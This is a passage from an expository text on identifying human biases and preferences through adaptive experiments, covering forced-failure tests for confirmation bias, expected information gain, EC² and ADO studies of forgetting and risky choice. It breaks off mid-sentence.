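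Suppose a method works 40% of the time, and the student recognises every success but mistakes half of the failures for successes. The student then perceives success at a rate of ν = 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, the same rate as an unbiased student whose method works 70% of the time. If the two students start with the same beliefs, their choices, perceived outcomes and updated beliefs have the same probabilities on the first evening, and therefore on every later evening. Biechy and colleagues conclude that an observer who sees only choices cannot tell these students apart.

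Their simulations were consistent with this. They generated 10,000 histories of up to 800 choices for each type of user, then tried to classify the users with logistic regression, boosted decision trees and an estimate of the best possible statistical rule. All three methods had an accuracy of 0.500, the same as random guessing. An observer who could also see the payoffs did learn which users were biased, and an experimenter who sets the payoffs has the same advantage.

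How much this matters depends on the bias. If a second method works 60% of the time, the student in the example perceives an 80% success rate, which is still higher than the 70% perceived for the first method. The tutor would rank the two methods correctly but underestimate the difference between them as 10 percentage points instead of 20. The ranking reverses only if v is larger than u, meaning that failures look like successes more often than successes do.

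Confirmation bias can do more damage, because it grows with the student's confidence. Biechy and colleagues assume that the student notices every success, but notices a failure with a probability of at most

C(1 − m)^p

where m is the success rate the student expects, C is positive and p is greater than 1. With C = 1 and p = 2, a student who expects a method to work half the time notices at most 25% of its failures. One who expects it to work 90% of the time notices at most 1%.

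Such a student can get stuck, because each failure they mistake for a success makes them more confident and less likely to notice the next one. Biechy and colleagues prove that a student who starts out doubtful enough about the alternatives has a positive probability of using an inferior method forever. In a simulation with four options, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users became locked into one that worked 50% of the time, although another worked 80% of the time. By round 1,000, the biased users' average regret was 17 times that of unbiased users. A tutor that treated the student's latest choice as the best one would copy the mistake, although this is a good strategy with a no-regret learner.

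### Forcing an option to fail

Biechy and colleagues propose detecting confirmation bias by making the user take one option several times in a row and making it fail every time. Suppose two students start with a belief of Beta(5, 1) about a method, so they expect it to work 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, the unbiased student's belief is Beta(5, 17), with an average of 23%. If the biased student took every failure for a success, their belief is Beta(21, 1), with an average of 95%. The observer then lets the students choose freely and classifies anyone who picks the same method again as biased.

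The theorem shows that for any error rate δ, a long enough run of failures makes the probability of a wrong classification at most δ, provided that the biased user is confident enough in the option at the start. For δ = 0.1, the formula gives 260 failures. In simulations, 16 were enough for 90% separation, meaning that some pattern of choices was 90 percentage points more likely from one type of user than from the other. An observer who started with even odds would then classify 95% of users correctly.

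In a gentler version, the observer never dictates a choice and makes the option fail only when the user picks it. Reaching the same separation took 27 rounds, but unbiased users soon stopped picking the option, so they faced only 9.6 forced failures on average, compared with 16.1 in the coercive version.

These results assume an extreme bias. The simulated users had C = 0.01 and p = 2, so a user who expected 83% success noticed fewer than 3 failures in 10,000. For δ = 0.1, the theorem covers only users who have less than a 2% chance of noticing even one forced failure in a run of any length. With C = 4, users at first noticed about 11% of failures. The coercive version still reached 90% separation after about 24 rounds, but the gentler one had not reached it after 600.

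No human subjects took part, so we do not know how strong the bias would be in people. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Qwen3-4B, a small language model that Biechy and colleagues asked to play the user. It reported failures as successes at most 35% of the time, even when given a history that made it confident. If people's bias is equally mild, the gentler test would probably not work on them.

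Biechy and colleagues prove that no schedule of forced failures can expose some static biases. For example, suppose a student recognises every failure but overlooks half of the successes. To this student, a method that works 80% of the time seems to work 40% of the time, and a forced failure looks exactly as it would to an unbiased student. In their model, forced successes could expose this bias, because the student would miss half of them.

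It is not known which interventions would reliably identify a static bias that makes some failures look like successes, as in the first example, although forced failures do affect users with this bias differently from unbiased users. It is also not known whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from choices alone, since the proof that biased and unbiased users behave identically applies only to static biases.

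Deceiving people about outcomes is also hard to justify. Biechy and colleagues expect that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users and reduce their trust, and they say fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They recommend low-stakes tests that people have agreed to, with evidence they can check. The deception would also mostly harm people who have no bias. An unbiased student would finish the test believing that a good method usually fails, while a strongly biased one would hardly notice anything wrong.

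### Why the impossibility theorem still holds

None of these results contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The theorem assumes that the learner is given the person's whole policy, including how the person acts when somebody has rigged the outcomes, so an intervention could not reveal any new behaviour.

Each method makes identification possible by ruling out most planners or reward functions in advance. Induced-value experiments assume that participants want the money. The response-time theorem assumes that larger differences in utility lead to faster choices. Biechy and colleagues assume that both types of user want successes, start with the same beliefs, choose by Thompson sampling and differ only in a particular kind of misperception.

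The test can easily misclassify a person who does not fit these assumptions. Biechy and colleagues mention habits, attitudes to risk and changing goals as other possible explanations for people's choices. The test would wrongly classify a student as biased if they noticed all 16 failures but kept making flashcards because they enjoy it.

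## How an adaptive experiment picks the next question

Biechy and colleagues designed their forced failures by hand, to separate two kinds of user. In an adaptive experiment, a computer does this design work again after every answer. The experimenter supplies a list of candidate models, a prior probability for each, and a set of possible questions. Every model must give a probability for every answer to every question. The computer then repeats four steps:

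1. Use the models to predict the answer to each question.
2. Calculate each question's expected information gain from those predictions.
3. Ask the question with the largest gain.
4. Update the models' probabilities using Bayes' rule, and start again.

Bayes' rule multiplies each model's probability by the probability that model gave to the person's answer, then rescales the results to add up to one. *Toward a New Application of Real-Time Electrophysiology* points out that the experimenter does not have to fix the number of questions in advance. The experiment can stop when one model becomes probable enough, or when even the best remaining question would provide too little information to be worth asking.

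Information gain is a reduction in entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a person takes the later payment with probability p, the entropy of their answer is

H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

This is one bit when p is 0.5 and zero when the answer is certain. The expected information gain of a question is

Gain = H(average p) − average of H(p) within each model

where both averages weight the models by their current probabilities. The first term measures how hard the answer is to predict for someone who does not know which model is right. The second measures how hard it would still be for someone who did know. Only the difference between them can help to identify the model.

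Subtracting the second term keeps the experiment from favouring questions whose answers are merely noisy. If every model predicts that a person will answer a question by tossing a coin, the answer is as unpredictable as possible but the gain is zero. An older rule called uncertainty sampling ignores the second term and picks the question with the least predictable answer. Golovin, Krause and Ray simulated noisy choices between gambles in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) and found that uncertainty sampling identified the right theory less often than choosing questions at random. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) describes expected information gain as the dominant criterion in the behavioural sciences.

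### The two money questions

Suppose an experimenter can ask only the two money questions. The today question offers $100 today or $110 tomorrow, and the 30-day question delays both payments by 30 days. The experimenter starts with four equally probable models: impatience, present bias, the rule "take the larger amount" and random choice. The table gives invented but plausible chances that a person who fits each model would take the later payment, then shows each model's probability after each answer.

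| Model | Takes $110 tomorrow | Takes $110 in 31 days | Probability at the start | After "later" to the 30-day question | After "sooner" to the today question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Present bias | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Larger amount | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The chances for present bias roughly match those predicted by quasi-hyperbolic discounting with a present-bias factor of 0.86, no other discounting, and a β of 2.56 per $10 of reward.

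For the today question, the average chance of "later" across the four models is 0.4625, which has an entropy of 0.996 bits. The entropies within the models are 0.722, 0.722, 0.286 and 1, which average 0.683, so the expected gain is 0.31 bits. For the 30-day question, the average chance is 0.6375, which has an entropy of 0.945 bits, and the entropies within the models average 0.619. The expected gain is 0.33 bits, so this question comes first.

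We get the same gain if we calculate entropy over the models instead of the answers. Four equally probable models have an entropy of 2 bits. The answer "later" would reduce it to 1.81 bits, and "sooner" to 1.44. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 1.67 bits, which is 0.33 fewer than at the start.

Suppose the person says "later". Bayes' rule multiplies the four starting probabilities by 0.2, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.5, and rescaling gives 0.08, 0.35, 0.37 and 0.20. Impatience now looks unlikely, and the leading models are present bias and the larger-amount rule, which give very different predictions for the today question. The gain from the today question rises to 0.38 bits, while the gain from repeating the 30-day question falls to 0.23, so the experiment switches to the today question. If the person had said "sooner" instead, the experiment would have repeated the 30-day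 question, because its gain would have been 0.17 bits, against 0.11 for the today question.

The person takes the $100 today. This choice nearly eliminates the larger-amount rule and raises the probability of present bias to 0.61, but about 1.5 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty remain. The experiment would return to the 30-day question next, because its gain is 0.24 bits, compared with 0.11 for the today question.

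The today question, a choice between money now and money tomorrow, cannot separate impatience from present bias, however often the experimenter asks it. Both models give "later" a chance of 0.2, so either answer multiplies their probabilities by the same number. If they were the only two candidates, the gain from this question would be H(0.2) − H(0.2) = 0. In the example, the 30-day answer made present bias 4.5 times as probable as impatience (0.9 / 0.2), and the ratio was still 4.5 after the today question.

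No choice of question can separate explanations that predict the same choices. For example, an experimenter could add Armstrong and Mindermann's error-free greedy planner as a fifth model, one that gives every answer the same probability as present bias does. After the same two answers, the two models would each have a probability of 0.38, and no later question about choices would change the ratio between them. The figure of 0.61 for present bias therefore depends on the experimenter's earlier decision to count a reversal as a bias.

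### Choosing a model or estimating a parameter

Candidate models usually have free parameters, such as a discount rate or β. *Knowing what to know* notes that the experimenter then needs a prior over each model's parameters as well as over the models. A model's prediction becomes an average over its parameter values, and each answer updates both sets of probabilities. This averaging penalises flexible models. A model that can fit any answer by adjusting its parameters gives no particular answer a high probability beforehand, so its own probability rises little when an answer arrives.

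Sometimes the experimenter already accepts a model and wants to estimate its parameters for a particular person. The calculation is the same, with parameter values in place of models, but the best question may be different, as Cavagnaro, Tang and colleagues (2009) point out in *Better data with fewer participants and trials*.

Suppose we know that a person has present bias and want to know how strong it is. The present-bias factor could be 0.938, the average that Cheung and colleagues found for money, or 0.75, their average for other rewards. We keep β at 2.56 per $10. On the today question, the person has a 69% chance of taking the later payment if the bias is the milder one and a 1% chance if it is the stronger one, so the expected gain is 0.45 bits. On the 30-day question, the chances are 92% and 87%, and the expected gain is only 0.004 bits. The 30-day question was the better first question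 for choosing between the four models, but it is almost useless for measuring the bias because neither payment is immediate.

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, explain that an experimenter can calculate the gain for almost any quantity of interest. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) divides a model's parameters into targets, which the experimenter wants to learn, and nuisance parameters, which the model needs but are not of interest themselves. It scores a question only by what it reveals about the targets. A reward learner could treat the person's values as the target and their biases as a nuisance. It would still have to update its beliefs about both after each answer, since Rainforth and colleagues warn that it would otherwise ignore information it had already collected.

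### From optimal design to experiments in psychology

Ray (2015), in *Efficient Methods for Empirical Tests of Behavioural Economics Theories*, traces the idea of optimizing an experiment to the philosopher Charles Peirce. Statisticians later developed separate criteria for D-optimal designs, which give the best estimates of one theory's parameters, and T-optimal designs, which are best for telling theories apart.

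Classical methods for designing experiments mostly relied on Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data would determine a parameter. Fisher information usually depends on the parameter's true value, so experimenters had to guess that value before they could design an experiment to estimate it. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts that the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed using information theory to compare experiments in 1956. His approach averages over everything the experimenter still considers possible, and it led to the formula for expected information gain.

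Adapting questions to the person also has a long history, which Ray dates to the intelligence tests of Binet and Simon in 1904. Computerised tests such as the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate schools, later adopted the practice. In psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli, an experimenter who wants to find the faintest light a person can see learns little from lights that are obviously visible or far too dim. Lights near the threshold are more useful, but the threshold differs between people, so the experimenter has to find it during the experiment. Kontsevich and Tyler published a Bayesian method in 1999 that estimates both the threshold and how steeply detection improves around it. In neuroscience, Paninski proposed choosing the input on each trial to maximise mutual information, another name for expected information gain, and proved a theorem about how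 effective this is.

These methods mostly estimated the parameters of a single model. Adaptive design optimization (ADO) extended the approach to choosing between rival theories of cognition. Cavagnaro, Myung and colleagues set out the version based on mutual information in *Adaptive Design Optimization* (2010). Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung explain in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People* that this measure is attractive because it can compare any number of models at once. Earlier criteria compared them in pairs.

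Cavagnaro, Tang and colleagues simulated using ADO to compare two theories of forgetting. In one, the chance of remembering a word falls exponentially with time. In the other, it follows a power curve, which drops faster at first and then levels off. At each stage the computer chose a delay, and a simulated participant whose memory followed the exponential curve tried to recall 30 items after it.

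The first delay was 16.1 seconds. The participant recalled 7 items, which happened to favour the wrong theory, and the probability of the exponential curve fell from 0.5 to 0.35. ADO then chose 96.4 seconds, where the exponential curve predicts almost no recall. The participant recalled nothing, and the probability rose to 0.70. The participant again recalled nothing at 96.8 seconds, which raised it to 0.98. With random delays, a typical run took six stages to reach 0.90. The true theory was among the candidates, so the comparison measures speed under favourable conditions. People have since taken part in ADO experiments on memory, risky choice and delayed rewards, with more mixed results.

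### Making the calculation fast enough

The gain is quick to calculate by hand when there are two possible answers and four models. It takes much more computation when the models have several parameters and the experimenter has thousands of questions to choose from. This is a problem because a participant will not wait ten minutes between questions.

The simplest solution is a grid. The experimenter allows each parameter a limited number of values and calculates every prediction before the participant arrives. With 50 discount rates, 50 values of β and 1,000 questions, the table has 2.5 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. With two more parameters of 50 values each, it would have 6.25 billion. *Optimizing the Design of an Experiment using the ADOpy Package* (Myung, Pitt and colleagues, 2019) introduces ADOpy, free software that lets psychologists run ADO without working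 out the mathematics. It uses grids and comes with ready-made tasks for perception, delayed rewards, and choice under risk and ambiguity.

The computer can avoid listing every combination by drawing parameter values at random from the current beliefs and averaging over them. If there are only a few possible answers, it can calculate the probability of each from the same sample. If the answer is a number on a continuous scale, or a long sequence of choices, the computer has to simulate answers too. For each simulated answer, it then needs another sample of parameter values to estimate how probable that answer was overall.

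This nested sampling is slow. Convergence rates from Rainforth and colleagues imply that making the typical error ten times smaller takes about 1,000 times as much computation, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average. Any finite inner sample also biases the estimate, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Later methods remove this bias and recover the ordinary rate. Because these estimates are noisy, *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) proposes choosing a probability distribution over designs instead of the single design with the highest estimated score.

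Cavagnaro and colleagues also used sampling to search for the best design. Their algorithm draws designs at random, each with a probability proportional to its expected gain. It then gradually raises the gains to higher powers. A design that is 10% better than another comes up 1.1 times as often at first, but about 117 times as often when the power reaches 50. Eventually nearly all the draws are close to the best design, and the computer never has to calculate every design's gain exactly.

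### Theories that cover many patterns of behaviour

Choosing each question by its expected information gain can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a person is consistent across the two money questions. Consistent people choose "later" twice or "sooner" twice, with equal probability. Inconsistent people choose "later" once, with equal probability on either question. Either way, the person has a 50% chance of choosing "later" on each question. Neither question has any expected gain on its own, but the two answers together show whether the person is consistent. A computer that looks only one question ahead would choose a third question over either of these if it offered even a hundredth of a bit.

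Golovin and colleagues developed a different criterion for problems like this, called equivalence class edge cutting (EC²). It groups the patterns of answers that belong to the same theory into a class. It draws an edge between every two patterns in different classes and weights the edge by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out the pattern at either end. The computer asks the question that is expected to cut the most weight, and stops when all the remaining patterns belong to one theory.

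In the consistency example, there are four patterns and four edges of equal weight. If the person answers "later" to the today question, that rules out the two patterns that begin with "sooner" and leaves only one edge. EC² therefore scores the first question as cutting three quarters of the total edge weight, although the probabilities of the two theories have not changed.

Grouping also keeps the experiment from pursuing details that do not matter. Suppose there are 100 patterns of behaviour, 99 belonging to theory A and one to theory B, and 100 questions that each check for a single pattern. Asking about theory B's pattern settles which theory is right. A rule based only on eliminating patterns would rank all the questions equally and would need about 50 of them on average.

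The same scheme can handle noise. If a person will make a mistake on exactly one question, the experimenter can make one copy of each theory per question, with the predicted answer to that question reversed. All the copies belong to the original theory's class, so the experimenter doesn't need to find out which answer was the mistake.

For EC², Golovin and colleagues prove that the expected number of questions is at most 2 · ln(1/p) + 1 times the smallest possible, where p is the probability of the rarest pattern. With 1,000 equally probable patterns, that is about 15 times. They also construct cases in which information gain does much worse than this. But the guarantee weakens quickly as noise increases. If noise could reverse any of 30 answers, there would be more than a billion patterns and the factor would be at least 43, more than the number of questions. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active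 Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that noisy tests may leave some edges uncut even after the experimenter has used them all.

Keeping track of a billion patterns is also impractical, so Golovin and colleagues tested a faster approximation. It squares the probability of each theory, adds up the squares, and picks the question expected to increase the total most. On the two money questions, with the four models from the table, this rule makes the same choices as information gain, starting with the 30-day question and switching after an answer of "later". But the approximation loses part of EC²'s advantage. It uses only the theories' probabilities, so in the consistency example it would also assign no value to either question.

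The evidence that it works better than information gain is mixed. Golovin and colleagues simulated people who chose between gambles with payoffs of −$10, $0 and $10 according to one of four theories of risky choice. The approximation identified the right theory significantly more often than information gain when each theory's parameters were known. When the parameters were uncertain, as they would be for real people, information gain did marginally better. Ray used EC² in BROAD, a method for economists, and reports that EC² needed significantly fewer questions than information gain in his simulations.

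EC² is also faster in practice, because a question's expected value can only fall as answers come in. The computer can therefore skip any question whose old value is already lower than the best new one. Ray found that skipping these questions made the method orders of magnitude faster, so participants could get each new question in real time.

Ray also notes that in any adaptive experiment with real payments, a participant who knows that early answers influence later questions might answer dishonestly to get questions that pay more. To do this well, the participant would have to predict what the algorithm will do, which Ray considers infeasible in practice.

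### Models that can only be simulated

All these methods need the probability that a model assigns to an answer. For some realistic models of learning, this probability takes too long to calculate, although the model itself is easy to run. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Simulator Models of Cognition* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks to design experiments for such models.

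One way to estimate an experiment's information gain is to test how well a neural network can identify the model behind simulated choices. The computer picks a model at random, simulates a participant in the proposed experiment, and feeds the choices to the network, which gives a probability for each model. If the network does well, the experiment must be informative. With four equally probable models, blind guessing gives the right one a probability of 0.25. If the network typically gives it 0.5, the experiment provides at least log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit. A poorly trained network can only underestimate the gain, as Rainforth and colleagues explain, so training the network and improving the experiment both raise the same estimate. Afterwards, the network can also convert a real participant's choices into model probabilities almost instantly.

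Valentin and colleagues use a related lower bound to design bandit tasks, the kind of repeated choice that Biechy and colleagues simulated. To distinguish three models of how people balance exploration against sticking with what works, their method selected one block of 30 choices in which two options never give a reward and the third gives one 60% of the time. In another block, two options always give a reward and the third never does. Experimenters had almost always used less extreme probabilities. In simulations, these tasks identified the right model considerably more often than conventional ones did. One likely reason is that when two options always give a reward, a preference between them can only come from habit or strategy.

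The method fixed every block of these designs before the experiment began, so they were not adaptive. Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2023) explain the method in a tutorial, *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning*, and try it with real participants. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) uses a similar approach to choose whole environments in which a person's behaviour should reveal the most about their cognitive parameters.

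### Planning more than one question ahead

ADO normally chooses each question as if it were the last, which can be a mistake even in the money example. Suppose there is time for exactly two questions, and the second will be whichever is better after the first answer. Starting with the 30-day question gives an expected total of 0.63 bits. Starting with the today question gives 0.64, although its immediate gain is smaller. If the person answers "later" to the today question, the larger-amount rule and random choice become the leading models, and asking the today question again would separate them well. If the person answers "sooner", impatience and present bias lead, and the 30-day question would separate them.

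The loss here is tiny, and looking ahead takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 questions and two possible answers, there are 2,000 possible histories after one question, 4 million after two and 8 billion after three. Dynamic programming reduces the work by working backwards from the final question. Kim, Pitt and colleagues (2017) applied it to behavioural experiments in *Planning Beyond the Next Trial in Adaptive Experiments*. Kim reports in a summary that the study gave insight into when planning ahead helps measure sensory thresholds, and that looking beyond the next trial is sometimes unnecessary.

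Deep adaptive design does the planning before the experiment. A neural network takes the questions and answers so far and returns the next question. The computer trains it on many simulated experiments to maximise the total information from all the questions. During the real experiment, the network responds almost instantly, because it does not have to update any probabilities or search through the questions. Researchers can use the same network for every participant. Rainforth and colleagues report that such networks have also gathered more information than one-step methods, partly because they plan ahead and partly because they avoid errors from approximate updating.

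More recent work extends this approach. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) also trains a network on the total gain from a whole sequence of experiments. *Step-DAD* (2025) trains a network beforehand and keeps refining it during the experiment. This takes some time, but it lets real answers influence the plan. A network trained only in advance learns entirely from simulated people, so its questions suit real participants only as far as the candidate models describe those participants.

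## Adaptive experiments on memory and risky choice

The first ADO experiments with people took up the question from the simulation described earlier, how quickly people forget. Cavagnaro and colleagues added a third candidate to the power and exponential curves, a hyperbolic one with the same form as hyperbolic discounting. Each curve gives the probability p of recalling a word after t seconds:

p = a · (t + 1)^(−b) for the power curve

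p = a · exp(−bt) for the exponential curve

p = a / (1 + bt) for the hyperbolic curve

All three drop steeply and then flatten, and earlier experiments with many participants had not shown which one describes people best.

Participants saw six words, rehearsed them for five seconds, and then read other words aloud so that they could not keep rehearsing. After a delay they typed the words they remembered. ADO chose three delays between 1 and 40 seconds for each participant, who studied nine lists at each delay. Each experiment had five participants, and the computer updated its probabilities after each participant. Cavagnaro and colleagues ran four such experiments, starting afresh each time.

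| Experiment | Power | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.525 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.886 | 0.029 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.343 | 0.507 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Experiments 2 and 4 clearly favour the power curve, while 1 and 3 do not rule anything out. A single participant could make a large difference. In Experiments 2 and 3, the first participant's answers favoured the power curve, and ADO chose nearly the same delays for the second. The second participant in Experiment 2 remembered a lot after the longest delay, which raised the power curve's probability to 0.91, whereas the second participant in Experiment 3 remembered less, which lowered the probability to 0.10.

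If everyone forgets along the same type of curve, we can multiply each curve's probabilities across the four experiments, which puts the power curve's probability above 99%. But Cavagnaro and colleagues suspect that a minority of people may follow one of the other curves. They could not test this because their design used a new person at every stage, so they recommend testing the same person throughout.

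They also worry that the models may understate how much people's scores vary. The models treat the 54 words a participant studies at each delay as 54 independent chances to remember, all with the same probability. The results varied about as much as this assumption allows, but it seems likely that people vary more, since a moment's inattention could make someone miss a whole list. If they do, ADO can treat an unusual score as evidence for the wrong curve. A noise model that allowed for such lapses would probably have made Experiments 2 and 4 less decisive, though it might not have changed which curve ranked first.

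Cavagnaro and colleagues also note that the delays ADO chose to separate these three curves might be poor for testing a fourth, and that the experimenters still had to decide for themselves how many delays and lists to use. They recommend ADO for confirming which of a few strong candidates is right, not for exploring.

### Gambles on which theories disagree

Gonzalez's *Using computer adaptive methods to select the next query* describes a 2013 study that extended ADO to risky choice and used simulations to test whether it could tell four theories apart. Expected utility multiplies the value of each prize by its probability and adds the results. Weighted expected utility gives some prizes more weight than their probability, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Original prospect theory applies a weighting curve to the probability of each prize separately. Cumulative prospect theory,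 the 1992 version, applies the curve to the chance of winning at least a given amount.

Suppose a person values money in proportion to its amount and can choose between $50 for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $50 and a 20% chance of nothing. The table shows what this gamble and a simpler one, with a 60% chance of $100, are worth under each theory. Both versions of prospect theory use Tversky and Kahneman's median curve for gains, and weighted expected utility counts the chance of winning nothing twice.

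| Theory | Three-outcome gamble | Choice | 60% chance of $100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $55.00 | Gamble | $60.00 | Gamble |
| Weighted expected utility | $45.83 | Sure $50 | $42.86 | Sure $50 |
| Original prospect theory | $52.87 | Gamble | $47.39 | Sure $50 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | $46.29 | Sure $50 | $47.39 | Sure $50 |

Someone who gambles both times fits expected utility, and someone who gambles only on the three-outcome option fits original prospect theory. A person who takes the sure $50 twice could fit either of the other two theories, so only that person would need another question.

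The study used simulated participants instead of people. It showed that ADO can find useful gambles when one of the four theories is true, but it could not show which theory describes people. It also could not show how people err, because simulated participants make only the errors that the experimenters program into them.

### Weighting curves that look alike

Researchers who accept cumulative prospect theory still disagree about the shape of the weighting curve. Also in 2013, the group that developed ADO compared five candidates, in simulations and then with people, using gains only. One was expected utility, in which w(p) = p. Another was Tversky and Kahneman's curve. The others were a curve proposed by Prelec, in versions with one and two parameters, and a curve called linear in log odds:

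w(p) = exp(−s · (−ln p)^r) for the two-parameter Prelec curve, with s = 1 in the one-parameter version

w(p) = s · p^r / (s · p^r + (1 − p)^r) for linear in log odds

In both formulas, r mainly controls how strongly the curve bends and s controls its height.

All the gambles in an experiment had the same three possible prizes. If these are $0, $50 and $100, cumulative prospect theory values a gamble at

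V = (1 − v) · w(chance of $100) + v · w(chance of at least $50)

where v is the value of $50 on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $100. The experimenter does not know v in advance and has to infer it along with the curve. This is a small version of the reward learner's problem, since v belongs to the person's values and the curve may be an error.

Two questions can separate them. The first offers a choice between $50 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $100 and an 80% chance of $50. The second offers a choice between a 30% chance of $50 and a gamble with a 10% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of $50. In both, the riskier option adds 10 percentage points to the chance of $100 and takes 10 points off the chance of winning at least $50. Under expected utility, the person must therefore take the safer option both times if v is above 0.5, or the riskier option both times if v is below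 0.5. Someone with a typical bent curve will often take the sure $50 in the first question and the riskier option in the second, which no value of v can explain without a bend in the curve.

ADO arrived at this kind of test on its own in a simulation that compared expected utility with Tversky and Kahneman's curve. When the simulated person followed the curve, ADO chose pairs of gambles that would reveal the switch. When the person followed expected utility, it checked that their attitude to the trade-off stayed the same across the range of gambles. In a run where a quarter of the answers were errors, the correct theory still ended up with more support, but more slowly and with some setbacks.

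The group then analysed the 30 answers from that noisy run with all five candidates. Tversky and Kahneman's curve, which had generated the answers, reached a probability of only 0.29, up from 0.20 at the start. The group could tell from these questions that the curve was bent, but not which formula it followed.

Two invented examples show why. The table gives weights for a linear-in-log-odds curve with r = 0.6 and s = 0.8, and a two-parameter Prelec curve with r = 0.58 and s = 1.07. The two curves never differ by more than 0.03.

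| Probability | Linear in log odds | Two-parameter Prelec |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.048 | 0.075 |
| 10% | 0.176 | 0.176 |
| 20% | 0.258 | 0.244 |
| 50% | 0.444 | 0.421 |
| 70% | 0.571 | 0.555 |
| 80% | 0.648 | 0.639 |
| 90% | 0.749 | 0.748 |

To tell these curves apart, we need a question whose answer depends on how steep each curve is in two places. Suppose gamble A offers a 10% chance of $100 and a 70% chance of $50, while gamble B offers a 20% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $50. If v is 0.5, the person prefers B when their curve rises more between 10% and 20% than between 70% and 80%. The linear-in-log-odds curve rises by 0.082 and 0.077 over these intervals, so a person with that curve picks B. The Prelec curve rises by 0.068 and 0.084, so a person with that curve picks A.

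Few questions separate similar curves. For one pair, the group counted 5,940 possible questions with probabilities in steps of five percentage points, and only 201 of them separated the curves. An experiment with 30 random questions would include about one of these. When ADO chose the questions in simulations, the group could identify the true curve conclusively.

No single theory was best for all the real participants. The two-parameter Prelec curve and the linear-in-log-odds curve each described more people than any other candidate. These curves let height and bend vary separately, which suggests that people differ in both. For two participants, expected utility was the most probable theory even though a more flexible curve fitted their choices better, because the improvement in fit was too small to justify the extra parameters. Adding random choice as a candidate changed the results for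 only one participant, for whom it had a probability of 0.47.

These results depend on the group's assumption that people are as likely to err on a close question as on an easy one. But in the noisy-rational model, errors are most common on close questions. The questions that separate similar curves are nearly always close. In the example, a person with the linear-in-log-odds curve values B at only 26 cents more than A, and a person with the Prelec curve values it at 78 cents less.

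With a fixed error rate of 25%, the person with the first curve would choose B 75% of the time and the person with the second 25% of the time, and the expected information gain is 0.19 bits. In the noisy-rational model with a β of 1 per dollar, they would choose B 56% and 31% of the time, and the gain is only 0.05 bits. An experimenter who wrongly assumed the fixed rate would expect about four times as much information from this question as it provides. With many such questions, the results would still tend to favour the right curve in this example, but the experimenter would be overconfident, and in a short experiment chance could favour the wrong curve. An earlier comparison that tied errors to the difference in value did favour a different curve, the one-parameter Prelec, and also found that the best weighting curve depended on which other functions the theory used.

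The noise model also affects whether repeating a question is worthwhile. With a fixed error rate, repeats can only show which gamble a person prefers, but if errors depend on the difference in value between the gambles, repeats also show how strong the preference is. The group suggests this may be why the probabilities stopped changing in one of its simulations.

If a reward learner picked the wrong one of two similar curves, it would matter mainly for choices involving rare events. With the curves in the table, a person who values money in proportion to its amount would pay $4.83 under one curve and $7.47 under the other for a 1% chance of $100. A learner that assumed the wrong curve would misjudge how much the person wanted the prize by about a third or a half, depending on which curve it assumed.

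### Ray's test of six theories of risk

Ray used BROAD, which chooses questions with the EC² criterion, to compare theories that differ much more. One was expected value, which has no parameters and treats people as indifferent to risk. Another was constant relative risk aversion, a form of expected utility in which each extra dollar matters less as a person gets richer. Ray also included the original and cumulative versions of prospect theory, and two versions of a theory from finance in which people dislike variance but like a high average payoff and positive skewness, as in a gamble with a small chance of a large win.

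The 57 participants, from UCLA and Caltech, each answered 30 questions that BROAD chose from 31,626 possible pairs of gambles. They started with $20 and could lose up to $20 or win up to $50, and Ray paid them for one choice picked at random.

| Theory | People it fitted best | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 17 | 30% |
| Original prospect theory | 14 | 25% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 11 | 19% |
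| Mean, variance and skewness | 9 | 16% |
| Mean, variance and skewness, normalised | 6 | 11% |
| Constant relative risk aversion | 0 | 0% |

Ray calls prospect theory the dominant class. Its two versions together fitted 25 people, the largest group but fewer than half of the participants. Their average loss aversion was 2.22 in the original version and 1.90 in the cumulative one, close to Brown and colleagues' average of 1.955.

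Some of the individual labels are unreliable. Ray also ran BROAD on simulated people whose theory he knew. After 50 questions, it mislabelled 41% of those who followed cumulative prospect theory as following the original version, and 40% of those who followed the unnormalised mean-variance-skewness theory as following expected value. The second error occurs because someone who cares only slightly about variance and skewness chooses almost like someone who does not care at all. Correcting the counts for these error rates would lower the number of people who fit expected value from 17 to about 11, and raise the number who fit the unnormalised theory from 9 to 15 or 16. The correction is rough because the real participants answered fewer questions and may not resemble the simulated ones.

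These labels would matter to a reward learner, because prospect theory explains a liking for long shots by probability weighting, while the mean-variance-skewness theory treats it as a preference.

The complete failure of constant relative risk aversion is surprising, because economists use it so widely. Ray suggests that it does well in other experiments because they leave out losses and very small probabilities. His assumption about wealth may be another reason. Everyone's first question offered a choice between these gambles:

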